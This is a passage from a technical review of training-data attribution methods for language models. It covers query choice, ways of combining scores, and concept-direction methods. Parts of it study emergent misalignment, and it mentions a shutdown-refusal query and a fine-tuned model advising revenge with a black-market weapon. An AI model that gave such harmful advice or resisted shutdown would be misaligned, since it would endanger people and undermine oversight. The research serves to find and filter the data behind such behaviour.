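For facts, TrackStar did best, with 35% on the 5.6-billion-token corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. A hit here had to mention both entities. Sindlinger and colleagues scored millions of sentences, and only a tiny fraction of them mention both entities for any one fact, so even 26% is far above chance.

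BM25 found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else. Its score on reflexives was perfect because the filter counted any sentence with a reflexive pronoun as a hit. The sentences in the pair differ only in their pronoun, so BM25's contrast ranks sentences containing "himself" highest, and these all count as hits. K-FAC's 30% looks poor by the same measure, because the filter found no reflexive pronoun in about seven in ten of its top sentences.

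The hits were also very close to the query in wording. In K-FAC's results for the 5.6-billion-token model, 96% of the retrieved sentences that had a reflexive used the same pronoun as the query. The corresponding figures were 99% for wh-islands, 89% for existential "there" and 79% for negative polarity items. The contrast partly explains this, since a sentence that makes "herself" more probable scores lower when "herself" is the wrong answer. Still, most of the hits are weak evidence that influence finds sentences that share a grammatical rule rather than a particular word.

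These percentages are approximate, partly because Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences from a corpus of 146 million, and the top ten from the whole corpus might contain a different mixture. They also checked two of the filters against hand-annotated sentences. The filter for existential "there" had a precision of 93% and found 78% of the true cases. For wh-islands both figures were 62%, so many of the apparent misses may be examples the filter overlooked, and some of the hits may be false.

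The choice of queries also affects the results. In an additional analysis, Sindlinger and colleagues divided each sentence's log-probability by its length before deciding which pairs to keep. For K-FAC, this raised the figure for reflexives from 30% to 46% and lowered the figure for negative polarity items, which had only 8 pairs left, from 51% to 28%. The model, corpus and attribution method were the same, so the difference comes entirely from which pairs were kept.

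They also compared the pairs that depended on the removed data with pairs that did not pass this test. Precision was higher on the first group in nearly all of the settings they tried, as expected if influence follows what the model learned, and they conclude that attribution is connected to learning. But the gap was small for reflexives and wh-islands. For these, a query found nearly as much relevant data when the model's success did not depend on that data, which would make sense if attribution depended largely on the query's wording.

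### When the correct sentence is enough

The influence contrast needs an incorrect partner for every query, and someone has to know which of the two is correct. This is often unrealistic outside grammar tests and multiple-choice questions. A refusal to be shut down, for example, has no single incorrect version. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone.

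Ranking by the contrast and ranking by the correct sentence found the property about equally often for existential "there", wh-islands and facts. For negative polarity items and reflexives, ranking by the contrast found it substantially more often.

A likely reason is how much of the correct sentence is about the property. The log-probabilities of "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" have the same first three terms, so subtracting one from the other leaves

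**log p(himself | The boy hurt) − log p(herself | The boy hurt)**

Using the correct sentence alone as the query also credits training data about boys and about hurting. Subtracting the gradients cancels this credit only approximately in the experiment, because Sindlinger and colleagues first scale each sentence's gradient to unit length. In "There are few cars", by contrast, the shared words "There are" are part of the construction, so they help to find relevant data and there is less to gain from removing them. Much the same is true of "Which girls ran?", where the whole sentence is an instance of the pattern.

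Negative polarity items are more like reflexives. A relation between two words, "not" and "anymore", makes the sentence correct. The test sentences come from naturally occurring text, and most of their other words are unrelated to it.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues give a different explanation. The right answer has training sentences that mention both entities. A wrong answer is one of many possible distractors and has no such sentences, so subtracting its influence changes little. They found the incorrect sentence less informative in grammar too, since "herself" is one of several ways to get "himself" wrong.

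A contrast can also remove useful information. With BM25, subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris" and leaves only "France" and "Germany". A sentence about France then scores about as well as one about Paris and France. BM25 did substantially better on facts without the subtraction.

So a single correct sentence can be enough if most of it expresses the behaviour. Otherwise the query needs to be paired with a second query, or to use an observable that doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, such as the concept directions covered later.

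### Errors or indirect evidence

A top-ranked sentence without the property may be noise, or the model may have learned something relevant from it. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most such misses by K-FAC on grammar queries had a recognisable connection to the query. For the query "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also has a pronoun that agrees with its subject. For negative polarity items, the misses included sentences with a negation but no polarity item, and sentences with a polarity item but no negation.

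Some caution is needed here because negation and possessive pronouns are common in ordinary English and would also appear in a random sample. Sentences containing them were also not enough by themselves. They stayed in the corpus when the sentences with the property were filtered out, and the model retrained on that corpus failed on every pair in the analysis. They may still have helped in combination with the sentences that had the property.

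Findings are mixed on whether language models learn grammar from indirect evidence. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, two earlier studies removed a construction from the training data and found that models still handled it, apparently by generalising from related constructions. Oba and colleagues (2024) instead inserted invented words into the training data, and their models learned a rule from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

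Model scale makes the misses harder to interpret. Precision on reflexives was higher for models trained on less text, and with more training text, more of the retrieved sentences were related constructions. Sindlinger and colleagues connect this with the more abstract influences that Grosse and colleagues saw in large models. On that reading, precision falls because the model generalises better, so a lower score does not mean worse attribution. But the largest model in this study had 356 million parameters, fewer than the smaller of the two models that Grosse and colleagues compared on the shutdown query.

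When the query is a fact, most of the top results mention only one of its two entities. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained one entity and 19% contained both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the typical result would be a sentence that mentions Paris but not France. A further 4% to 9% stated the relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" with Germany instead of France.

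Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the 8-billion-parameter model, where 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. They suggest that such passages raise the general probability of that answer, whatever the question. Some of the passages look like reasonable evidence for a guess. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. If the model links the first name with Ethiopia, it could get the answer right without knowing anything about Shumye. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, a top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam.

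Other results are noise. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an announcement for a comics podcast. Another query returned a page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English". Chang and colleagues suspect that repetitive passages like this one score well because a passage's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, so many slightly relevant repetitions add up.

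They also traced the model's wrong answers on 1,592 questions back to training passages. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also true. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the benchmark lists him as a comedian. Far more of the passages matched only part of a name, which is consistent with the model guessing from partial information.

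For the Wikipedia facts, the way the corpus was filtered is a reason not to treat every single-entity sentence as an error. To filter out a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mention both entities and, for any entity with fewer than 30,000 mentions, also the sentences that mention it without the other. They did so because Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) had found that removing only the joint mentions only partly suppresses a fact. The data whose removal made the model lose the fact therefore included many single-entity sentences, but the scoring counted them as misses. Because both kinds of sentence were removed together, the retraining can't show which kind was needed to learn the fact.

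## How are sets of queries chosen and combined?

A set of queries can average out the effects of any one query's wording, but only where the wording differs between queries. The wording effects that remain depend on where the queries come from, which ones the researcher keeps, and how the researcher combines their scores.

### Where queries come from

Hand-written prompts represent the situations in which someone expected to see the behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses 44 such prompts from earlier work to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data, such as wrong career advice, starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. Such a list omits contexts nobody thought of, and its proportions are arbitrary. Two of the prompts are about scuba diving and one about a pan of burning oil, so a plain average over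 the prompts gives diving twice the weight of kitchen fires.

Queries sampled from a benchmark represent its questions, including their answer format, which strongly affects gradients. They can also lead a method to credit training examples that are similar to the queries in irrelevant ways. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for attribution methods, includes a test in which the queries come from datasets of unsafe prompts and the method has to find fewer than 100 unsafe training examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless examples included refusals of toxic requests, probably because those requests resemble the ones in the queries, even though the replies are safe.

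The model's own outputs represent what the model actually does on some set of prompts. Simply averaging them does not work, however. If p(y|x) is the probability of output y after prompt x, then

**Σ_y p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = Σ_y ∇p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0**

The average gradient over outputs sampled from the model has an expected value of zero, so any ranking based on it reflects only sampling noise. Weighting each output's gradient by a score r(y) for the behaviour fixes this, because the expected value is then the gradient of the expected score, Σ_y p(y|x) r(y).

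Paulo and colleagues use a weighting of this kind. They sample ten completions per prompt, and another language model, the judge, rates each one from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They then weight each completion's gradient by how far its rating lies from the mean for that prompt. Harmful and harmless answers count in opposite directions, so features common to both, such as being in English, largely cancel. The remaining bias comes from the prompts and the judge, since a training example gets credit for making the model give answers that this judge rates as misaligned.

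A paraphrase set contains different wordings of the same query. Using one is the most direct way to reduce the effect of a single query's wording, but paraphrases by one writer or one model may share a style, and they usually share a language and a length. They also provide little information about other instances of the behaviour. For example, twenty wordings of a question about the capital of France give a better estimate of the data behind that fact, but almost no information about the data behind other capitals.

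Researchers can also generate sequences by rule, as with the invented presidents in the previous section or the repeated random tokens used to study induction heads. This lets them control every property of the text and makes the training data unlikely to contain the query. But the sequences represent only text generated by the same rule. A model may process them differently from ordinary text, and a curvature correction may magnify whatever makes them unusual.

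Overlap with the training data is a risk for all the other sources, because an example usually has a large influence on itself. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) measures this effect in fine-tuning, using a method that picks examples whose gradients match those of the rest of the current batch. When each example's own gradient also counted towards its target, performance fell by 2.79 points and the error in the estimated gradient rose from 0.61 to 1.38. In attribution, if a benchmark question leaked into the corpus, its copy there would likewise rank near the top. That result would be correct for the question itself but poor evidence about the skill the question is meant to represent.

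### How filters shift the ranking

Researchers often discard some of the queries they collect, for example by keeping only those that the model answers correctly. This makes sense when the aim is to find which training data a skill came from, but the resulting ranking of training data is based only on queries where the model succeeds. Training data that makes a wrong answer more likely may matter most on the queries where the model fails, which this filter removes.

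A filter also changes the mix of wordings if some wordings pass more often than others. In the earlier example with three training examples, A matched one style of wording and B contributed only to the behaviour. A overtook B when the queries' mean wording component rose above 0.5. Suppose half the queries have a wording component of +1 and half have −1, and the filter keeps a fraction p of the first half and r of the second. The mean wording component of the remaining queries is then

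**(p − r) / (p + r)**

This is above 0.5 when p is more than three times r. If the filter keeps 80% of one style and 20% of the other, the mean is 0.6, and A ranks first with a score of 3.4 to B's 3. Without the filter, B would rank first with a score of 3 to A's 1.

Keeping the queries that show the behaviour most strongly could easily have this effect. Paulo and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers most often to prompts about safety and harm, which tend to ask for advice. A filter for the worst answers would therefore favour requests for advice, and attribution would then favour training examples that resemble them. The filter would also keep answers that the judge wrongly rated as bad. Centring the ratings within each prompt reduces the first problem, since a prompt no longer gains weight just because all its answers are bad. However, a prompt whose ten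 answers all get the same rating then contributes nothing, even if all ten are harmful.

The model's confidence in a query also affects how much that query contributes to an average of raw gradients. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, so among the queries a model gets right, the borderline ones tend to dominate the average. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) goes further and deliberately favours training examples that help with the hardest queries. That may suit the choice of new training data, but it shifts attribution towards what the model has barely learned.

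### Four rules and four winners

After choosing the queries, the researcher must combine each training example's scores across queries to produce one ranking. With cosine similarity, as shown earlier, averaging the query gradients can give a different ranking from averaging the scores. Rules that use each example's maximum score or its ranks across queries can give rankings that differ from both.

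Suppose three queries have perpendicular gradients of lengths 4, 1 and 1. The table gives the cosine of each query with four training examples, followed by the result of each rule. The top-ranked example under each rule is in bold.

| Example | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Cosine with mean gradient | Mean cosine | Highest cosine | Sum of ranks (lowest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | **0.66** | 0.23 | 0.70 | 9 |
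| R | 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.29 | **0.42** | 0.90 | 8 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.38 | **0.95** | 7 |
| T | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **6** |

P ranks first by mean gradient because the first query's gradient is four times as long as the others'. R ranks first by mean cosine, which weights every query equally. S has the best single match. T comes second on every query, which gives it the lowest sum of ranks.

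Another way to merge rankings is round-robin selection, which takes the best remaining example for each query in turn. If three examples are to be chosen, it selects P, R and S and leaves out T, which has the best sum of ranks. Round-robin can select an example that ranks highly for only one query, while the sum of ranks favours examples that rank fairly well for all of them.

Averaging a training example's scores across queries is suitable when the queries are repeated measurements of one behaviour. If they are examples of several behaviours, the maximum is more suitable because a training example may be responsible for one kind of query and irrelevant to the rest. However, the maximum is more sensitive to noise. If an unrelated training example's scores on 100 queries are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their average will typically be within about 0.1 of zero, while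 their maximum will be about 2.5.

Published methods differ in how they combine scores across queries. *EvoSelect* (2026) describes selection by the average score over the target examples as a common strategy, whereas *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) ranks training examples by their highest score on any test example.

### LESS, which averages and then takes the maximum

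*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known method for choosing training data from a few target examples, combines the two. The goal was to pick the most useful 5% of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples for a particular benchmark.

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the candidates for four passes, and save a checkpoint after each pass. Only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter) changes.
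2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that the Adam optimiser would make for each candidate, and compress it to 8,192 numbers by random projection.
3. Divide the target examples into subtasks, such as school subjects or languages. At each checkpoint, average the loss gradients within each subtask.
4. Take the cosine between each candidate's update and each subtask's average gradient, and sum over checkpoints, weighting by the learning rate.
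5. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, and train on the top 5%.

If ḡⱼ(θᵢ) is the average gradient of subtask j at checkpoint i, Γ(z, θᵢ) is the update for candidate z and ηᵢ is the learning rate, the score is

**score(z) = maxⱼ Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(ḡⱼ(θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))**

The amount of averaging depends on the benchmark. MMLU had 285 target examples, five for each of 57 subjects, and BBH had 69, three for each of 23 tasks. TyDiQA, a question-answering benchmark in nine languages, had only one target example per language, so the rule takes a maximum with no averaging, and a candidate could qualify because of its similarity to a single question.

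Nine questions were still enough to select useful training data. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the selected 5%, it scored 56.2 on TyDiQA, compared with 52.7 for a random 5% and 54.0 for the full dataset. The corresponding scores were 50.2, 46.5 and 51.6 on MMLU, and 41.5, 38.9 and 43.2 on BBH.

LESS selects data to help future training, whereas attribution aims to identify the data that shaped an existing model. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their influence measure does not support counterfactual reasoning, such as inferring what a model would have done without a particular example. It also scores each candidate separately, so two copies of a useful example both rank highly, although the second may add little. Like LESS, the data-selection studies in the rest of this section can show that one rule or set of queries picks more useful training data than another, but not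 that it identifies the data behind a behaviour more accurately.

### Which rule picks the most useful data?

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules while keeping the LESS gradients the same, using query sets of 8 to 81 examples. Scoring each candidate by its highest similarity to any query did worse than the other rules on three of five benchmarks, perhaps because it picked data close to only some of the queries. Round-robin selection tended to do best for small selections, and rules that used optimal transport to spread the selection over the query set did better for larger ones. None of these patterns held consistently with a different candidate pool, so the results don't establish a best rule.

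One reason the maximum can fail is that some queries produce higher scores than others across the whole training set. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang et al., 2025) ran LESS with equal numbers of queries from seven benchmarks. MMLU received much higher average influence than BBH, even though the training pool resembled MMLU less than it resembled BBH. The selection therefore favoured data for MMLU, yet the model trained on the selected 10% of the data scored 64.7 on MMLU, slightly below the 64.9 from a random selection.

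Cosine similarity did not make influence comparable across queries. Benchmarks with shorter answers tended to have higher average influence, and the correlation between average influence and answer length was −0.77 across six of the seven benchmarks. Across individual queries, the correlation was only −0.08, so answer length explains at most part of the difference.

BIDS, a method from Dai and colleagues, first standardises each query's scores by subtracting their mean over the training set and dividing by their standard deviation. It then selects examples one at a time, each time adding the one whose influence on some query most exceeds the current selection's average influence on that query. The table gives the average over the seven benchmarks for Llama-3-8B trained on 10% of the data.

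| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 44.9 |
| Mean within each benchmark, then maximum (LESS) | 44.4 |
| Sum over all queries | 44.6 |
| Maximum over all queries | 45.0 |
| Maximum after standardising | 45.6 |
| BIDS | 46.0 |

The range is small, at 1.6 points, but standardising also helped in the other settings Dai and colleagues tried. Standardising is the more relevant of BIDS's two steps for attribution. Dividing by a query's standard deviation changes how much that query counts in an average-based ranking, whereas subtracting its mean shifts every training example's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. BIDS's second step depends on which examples it has already selected, so the result describes a useful collection of data and does not give each example a separate influence score.

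Avoiding duplicates brings similar gains. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) replaces top-k selection with a rule that rewards similarity to the queries and penalises similarity among the selected examples, which raised MMLU accuracy from 45.9 to 47.4. In an attribution ranking, though, near-duplicates are worth keeping because they may matter only as a group.

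### Changing the number and source of queries

Paulo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on attribution. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples and retraining lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing examples at random made little difference. The pattern was the same when they computed influence from only half of the 44 prompts and tested the retrained models on all of them. Queries from one type of prompt, such as questions about the model's worldview, also worked reasonably well for the other types.

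These retraining tests are evidence that the ranking reflected more than the wording of particular prompts. But they remove about 1,180 examples at a time, so they cannot show whether two halves of the prompt list would produce the same top ten. Both halves also came from the same list, so they may lack the same kinds of prompts.

Data-selection studies also report that small query sets can work well. *GradAlign* (2026) chooses problems for reinforcement learning by comparing their gradients with those of a validation set. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it reached test accuracies of 32.7%, 32.1% and 34.0% with validation sets of 10, 30 and 100 problems. The baselines reached 10.4% to 28.2%. However, Countdown is a single, narrow type of puzzle, so ten problems may represent it better than ten prompts represent misalignment.

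*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compared the selections themselves. It ranked a million web documents by their similarity to questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, using neuron activations instead of gradients. The top 20% of documents ranked with 200 questions overlapped by 94% with the top 20% ranked with all 10,000. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 20%. At 200,000 documents, this cutoff is much looser than in most attribution studies, which look at the first ten or hundred.

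The source of the queries can matter more than their number. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 326,000 examples to train a model for seven tasks at once, using similarity between the model's internal representations. The average score was 50.9 with queries from the seven tasks, 50.4 with queries from Arena Hard (a set of difficult requests to chatbots), and 47.8 with queries from WildChat (a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations). Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference between the first two may be due to chance.

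A theoretical result by Nayak and colleagues helps to explain why more queries from the wrong source would not help. They bound the loss on a test set by a sum of terms that includes

**W₁(selected data, queries) + W₁(queries, test set)**

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one set of points must move to match another. Better selection can reduce only the first distance. The second depends entirely on how well the queries represent the test set. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so the bound is a guide and not a guarantee.

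The diversity of queries has had less direct testing. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* groups its potential queries by meaning so that they cover different topics. It estimates a training example's influence from how much the example helps when it appears in the prompt, without using gradients. The selected data was most effective with both the query grouping and a similar diversity requirement on the training examples, but even without them, training on the selected data beat training on the full dataset.

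### The cost of each query

Computing gradients for the training data usually takes most of the compute in an influence calculation. A study that handles M queries separately over N training examples, without storing anything, computes M × N training gradients, which is a billion for 100 queries and 10 million examples. Grosse and colleagues reduce this number by query batching. They hold many curvature-corrected query gradients in memory, compute each training gradient once, and compare it with all the stored query gradients before discarding it. One batch of 100 queries then needs only 10 million training gradients, plus a billion comparisons that each take much less compute than a gradient.

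Memory limits the size of the batch, because a full query gradient has as many entries as the parameters it covers. Low-rank compression makes room for more. Within one layer, the gradient is a matrix, and it can be approximated by a few pairs of vectors:

**G_q ≈ Σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ**

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full matrix has about 67 million entries. Thirty-two pairs of vectors have 655,360 entries in total, about 1% as many. Using these pairs, the layer's contribution to the score is Σₖ uₖᵀ G_z vₖ, where G_z is the uncompressed gradient of the training example.

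The approximation works because each token adds one pair of vectors to the gradient, so a 20-token query has a gradient of rank at most 20. The EK-FAC correction can raise the rank, so the compression may lose some information.

Averaging saves more compute. A researcher who wants only the mean score can average the query gradients first and compare the training data with a single vector, so a thousand queries take little more compute than one. This also works for mean cosines, if each query gradient is scaled to unit length before averaging. But averaging discards the individual scores, so the researcher can't use maxima or ranks, or measure how much the queries disagree. An average over many different queries also has a higher rank, so the low-rank compression works less well on it.

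The alternative is to store compressed training gradients, as LESS does. Computing them for the 270,000 candidates took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. Selecting data for a new benchmark then took less than a minute. *LESSER* (2026) reduces these initial requirements by using only the gradients of the model's output layer. Those gradients may be adequate for choosing training data, but they would be poorly suited to questions about a component in an earlier layer.

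### Choosing queries adaptively

All of these studies fix their queries before ranking the training examples. An adaptive method would use the first results to decide which queries to add, for instance ones that separate training examples with nearly equal scores. No such method appears to have been tested for attribution.

The closest work is *RoboDrop* (2026), which filters demonstrations for training robots. It compares each demonstration with the validation examples most similar to it, so the queries differ between training examples. Using the ten nearest validation examples gave an average AUROC of 88.33, compared with 86.54 for only the nearest (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). But the set of validation examples is fixed in advance, and the aim is to detect poor demonstrations, not to explain a behaviour.

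Matching queries to training examples in this way would also complicate an influence ranking, because scores based on different queries are not directly comparable. Scoring every training example on the added queries avoids that problem. However, queries chosen because they separate the current top-ranked examples will tend to exaggerate the gap between them, so a fair test would need a second set of queries that was not used in making that choice.

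## Can a direction inside the model replace a loss on chosen text?

Most of the queries described so far measure the probability of some chosen text, so their gradients partly reflect its wording. Concept Influence, a method from Kowal and colleagues, instead measures how strongly the model represents a trait such as "evil" while it processes a query sequence. It then ranks training examples by how much they strengthened that representation.

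As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activation. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, adding an "evil" direction to the activation makes the model's answers more malicious. Concept Influence uses such a direction as part of the query.

### From a loss to a direction

Let a(x) be the activation of one layer on a query sequence x, and let v be the concept direction. The observable is the dot product

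**f_v(x) = v · a(x)**

Its gradient follows from the chain rule. If J(x) is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each activation with respect to each parameter, then ∇f_v(x) = J(x)ᵀv, and the influence score is

**I_v(z,x) = −vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)**

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign. Keeping it means that a positive score strengthens the trait.

Concept Influence uses the same v for every query. For an ordinary query, the gradient of the completion's log-probability with respect to the activation would take the place of v, and that gradient depends on the completion's wording. But even with a fixed v, J(x) depends on the query sequence, as Kowal and colleagues point out, so the choice of text still affects the ranking.

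A single linear layer shows how. Suppose that a(x) = W h(x), where h(x) is the input to the layer and W contains its parameters. The gradient of v · a(x) with respect to W is v h(x)ᵀ. Let d(z) be the direction in which the activation on training example z would have to move to reduce the loss on z fastest. With H = I and one token in each text, the score is

**I_v(z,x) = (v · d(z)) × (h(x) · h(z))**

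The first factor measures whether z pushes the model towards the concept. The second measures how similar z and the query sequence are at the input to this layer. Suppose the first factor is 1 for training example P and 2 for Q. If a query's similarity is 0.9 to P and 0.3 to Q, the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, and P ranks first. With the same concept direction but a query whose similarities are 0.2 and 0.8, the scores are 0.2 and 1.6, and Q ranks first.

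The choice of layer also affects which training examples get credit. Kowal and colleagues use directions at layer 20 of one model and layer 16 of another. The activation at layer 20 does not depend on the parameters of later layers, and their curvature correction, EK-FAC, treats layers separately. If a training example changed how later layers use an existing representation of evil, it would therefore get no credit for that change.

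### Where the query sequence drops out

Kowal and colleagues derive two much faster methods from Concept Influence by simplifying the formula in four steps.

1. **Set H = I.** The score becomes vᵀ M d(z), where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ. The query sequence still matters because it affects M.
2. **Set M = I.** The score becomes v · d(z), and the query sequence drops out. This step assumes that when training on z shifts the activation on z, it shifts the activation on every other text in the same way. In the linear example, it sets the similarity between every pair of texts to 1.
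3. **Replace d(z) with a difference in activations.** The model writes its own response y′ to the training prompt p, and the score becomes v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)], where y is the response in the training data. This is the projection difference, which comes from earlier work on "persona vectors" by Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025).
4. **Drop the model's own response.** The score becomes v · a(p, y), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

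The last step saves the time needed to write a response to every training prompt. But the vector filter can then give a high score to an example that closely resembles what the model already writes, even though the model would learn little from that example.

For 1,000 training examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142 seconds. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. The two faster methods also need only the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning.

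### Filtering data and retraining

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods on emergent misalignment, as in the earlier experiment with bad career advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned:

- **Misaligned Opinions:** answers to survey questions with strong biases, invented statistics and conspiracy theories.
- **Bad Medical Advice:** for example, advice that a person with diabetes should skip every third dose of insulin.
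- **Insecure Code:** programs with security holes.
- **GSM8K Mistakes:** school mathematics with errors, such as doubling a number when the problem says to halve it.

They ranked the examples with each method, removed the most or the least influential ones, and retrained the model. A language-model judge then scored the retrained model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

Kowal and colleagues found that Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence on all four datasets when they tested Qwen for the evil trait. Training only on highly ranked examples could also produce a higher evil score than training on the full dataset. For Insecure Code, the score was about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with a subset selected by influence.

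The faster methods also beat ordinary influence on the opinions and medical data. But on GSM8K Mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference became less reliable. The assumption in the second step may not hold here, since training on a wrong sum may not shift the activation on a question about revenge in the way it shifts the activation on the sum itself. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient-based methods when the fine-tuning data is far from the situations of interest.

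The methods ranked differently for sycophancy. On Qwen, the projection difference was the best method for the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, so comparing the training response with the model's own response helped find the data that would make it more sycophantic. On Llama, ordinary influence did worse for both traits than the methods that use a concept direction.

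Kowal and colleagues used the same source of query sequences for Concept Influence and ordinary influence. They collected the fine-tuned model's answers to the evaluation prompts, ranked them by the judge's rating of how strongly they showed the trait, and averaged the gradients of the top few. They report little difference between using the top one and the top five. Their description is ambiguous, but the comparison seems to vary the number of answers used as queries. If so, the top answer is also one of the five, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would happen with different queries. They also used the same answers to measure the trait, so the retraining results do not show that the rankings carry over to new prompts.

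Some of Concept Influence's advantage over a plain loss may come from the contrast used to build the persona vector. The vector is usually built by subtracting activations on answers without the trait from activations on answers with it. A plain loss on an evil answer has no such subtraction, so it also credits training data about the answer's subject. A fairer comparison would be against the difference in influence between evil and harmless answers to the same prompt.

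Even so, changing the observable changed the rankings a lot. Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence correlated at 0.37 to 0.45, except on the medical data. Both methods used EK-FAC and chose their queries in the same way, so most of the difference should come from the observable. The three methods that use a concept direction nearly always agreed more closely with one another than the two faster methods did with ordinary influence.

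### The revenge prompt

One query illustrates what kind of data each method finds. Kowal and colleagues asked a Qwen model fine-tuned on Misaligned Opinions, "How would you approach getting revenge on someone who hurt you deeply?" The model recommended buying a weapon on the black market and also mentioned identity verification, privacy concerns and freedom-of-speech laws.

To summarise the influential data, they grouped training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can label. For each feature, they then added up the influence of the examples that activated it. With ordinary influence, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, they concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and the influence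 came almost entirely from the misaligned half of the data.

Kowal and colleagues attribute the first list to incidental topics in the query. That is plausible for the legal terms, but the answer they print does not mention tax or food, so the tax and food features may be noise. They also report that the top feature's influence was nearly 2,000 times as high under Concept Influence. This ratio has little meaning because one method measures a change in log-probability and the other a change in activation, which have different units.

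A retraining test gives broader support than this one example. Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of examples by feature, and removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the evil score more. The difference was largest when they removed between a quarter and four-fifths of the data.

### A mixed result on ordinary conversations

The emergent-misalignment datasets are artificial, and bad examples make up half of each. Kowal and colleagues also used OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part, which raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then ranked the data by its estimated contribution to evil and trained new models on only the safest examples.

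The vector filter, the crudest method, did best. Trained on the safest 5% of the data, the model scored 67 on MTBench, the same as with the full dataset, and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence with more than 10% of the data, and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, with very little data.

The evil scores here all lie within about two points on a 100-point scale, so the experiment can barely distinguish the methods. It is still evidence against the claim that the more exact formula generally gives the more useful ranking. Once the direction was fixed, the best ranking used no query sequence.

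### Directions also come from chosen prompts

*Persona Matters* (2026) computes the direction using the method from the persona-vector work. The model answers 20 questions under instructions that encourage a trait and under instructions that encourage its opposite, with five versions of each. The paper keeps the answers that a judge rates at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and for coherence. The direction is the average activation on the answers with the trait minus the average on the answers without it.

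The instructions, questions and judge therefore do much the same job as a probe set. The dependence is exact for the vector filter. If the direction is the average of m differences, v = (1/m) Σᵢ δᵢ, where δᵢ comes from one pair of answers, then

**v · a(z) = (1/m) Σᵢ δᵢ · a(z)**

An example's score is the average of the scores it would get from each pair alone. Concept Influence is also linear in v, so it has the same property for a fixed query sequence. The earlier results on averaging queries therefore also apply to pairs of answers.

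*SYNC* (2026) gives the usual argument for the recipe, that averaging the differences cancels what each pair has in common and leaves the trait. This does cancel the subject of the question, which both answers share. But if the evil answers are also shorter or more theatrical than the harmless ones, the direction will include those differences too.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how much the prompts matter by building directions with seven types of prompt for each of several datasets. Directions from the same dataset but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but on average they were about equally good at steering the model (changing its behaviour by adding the direction to its activations).

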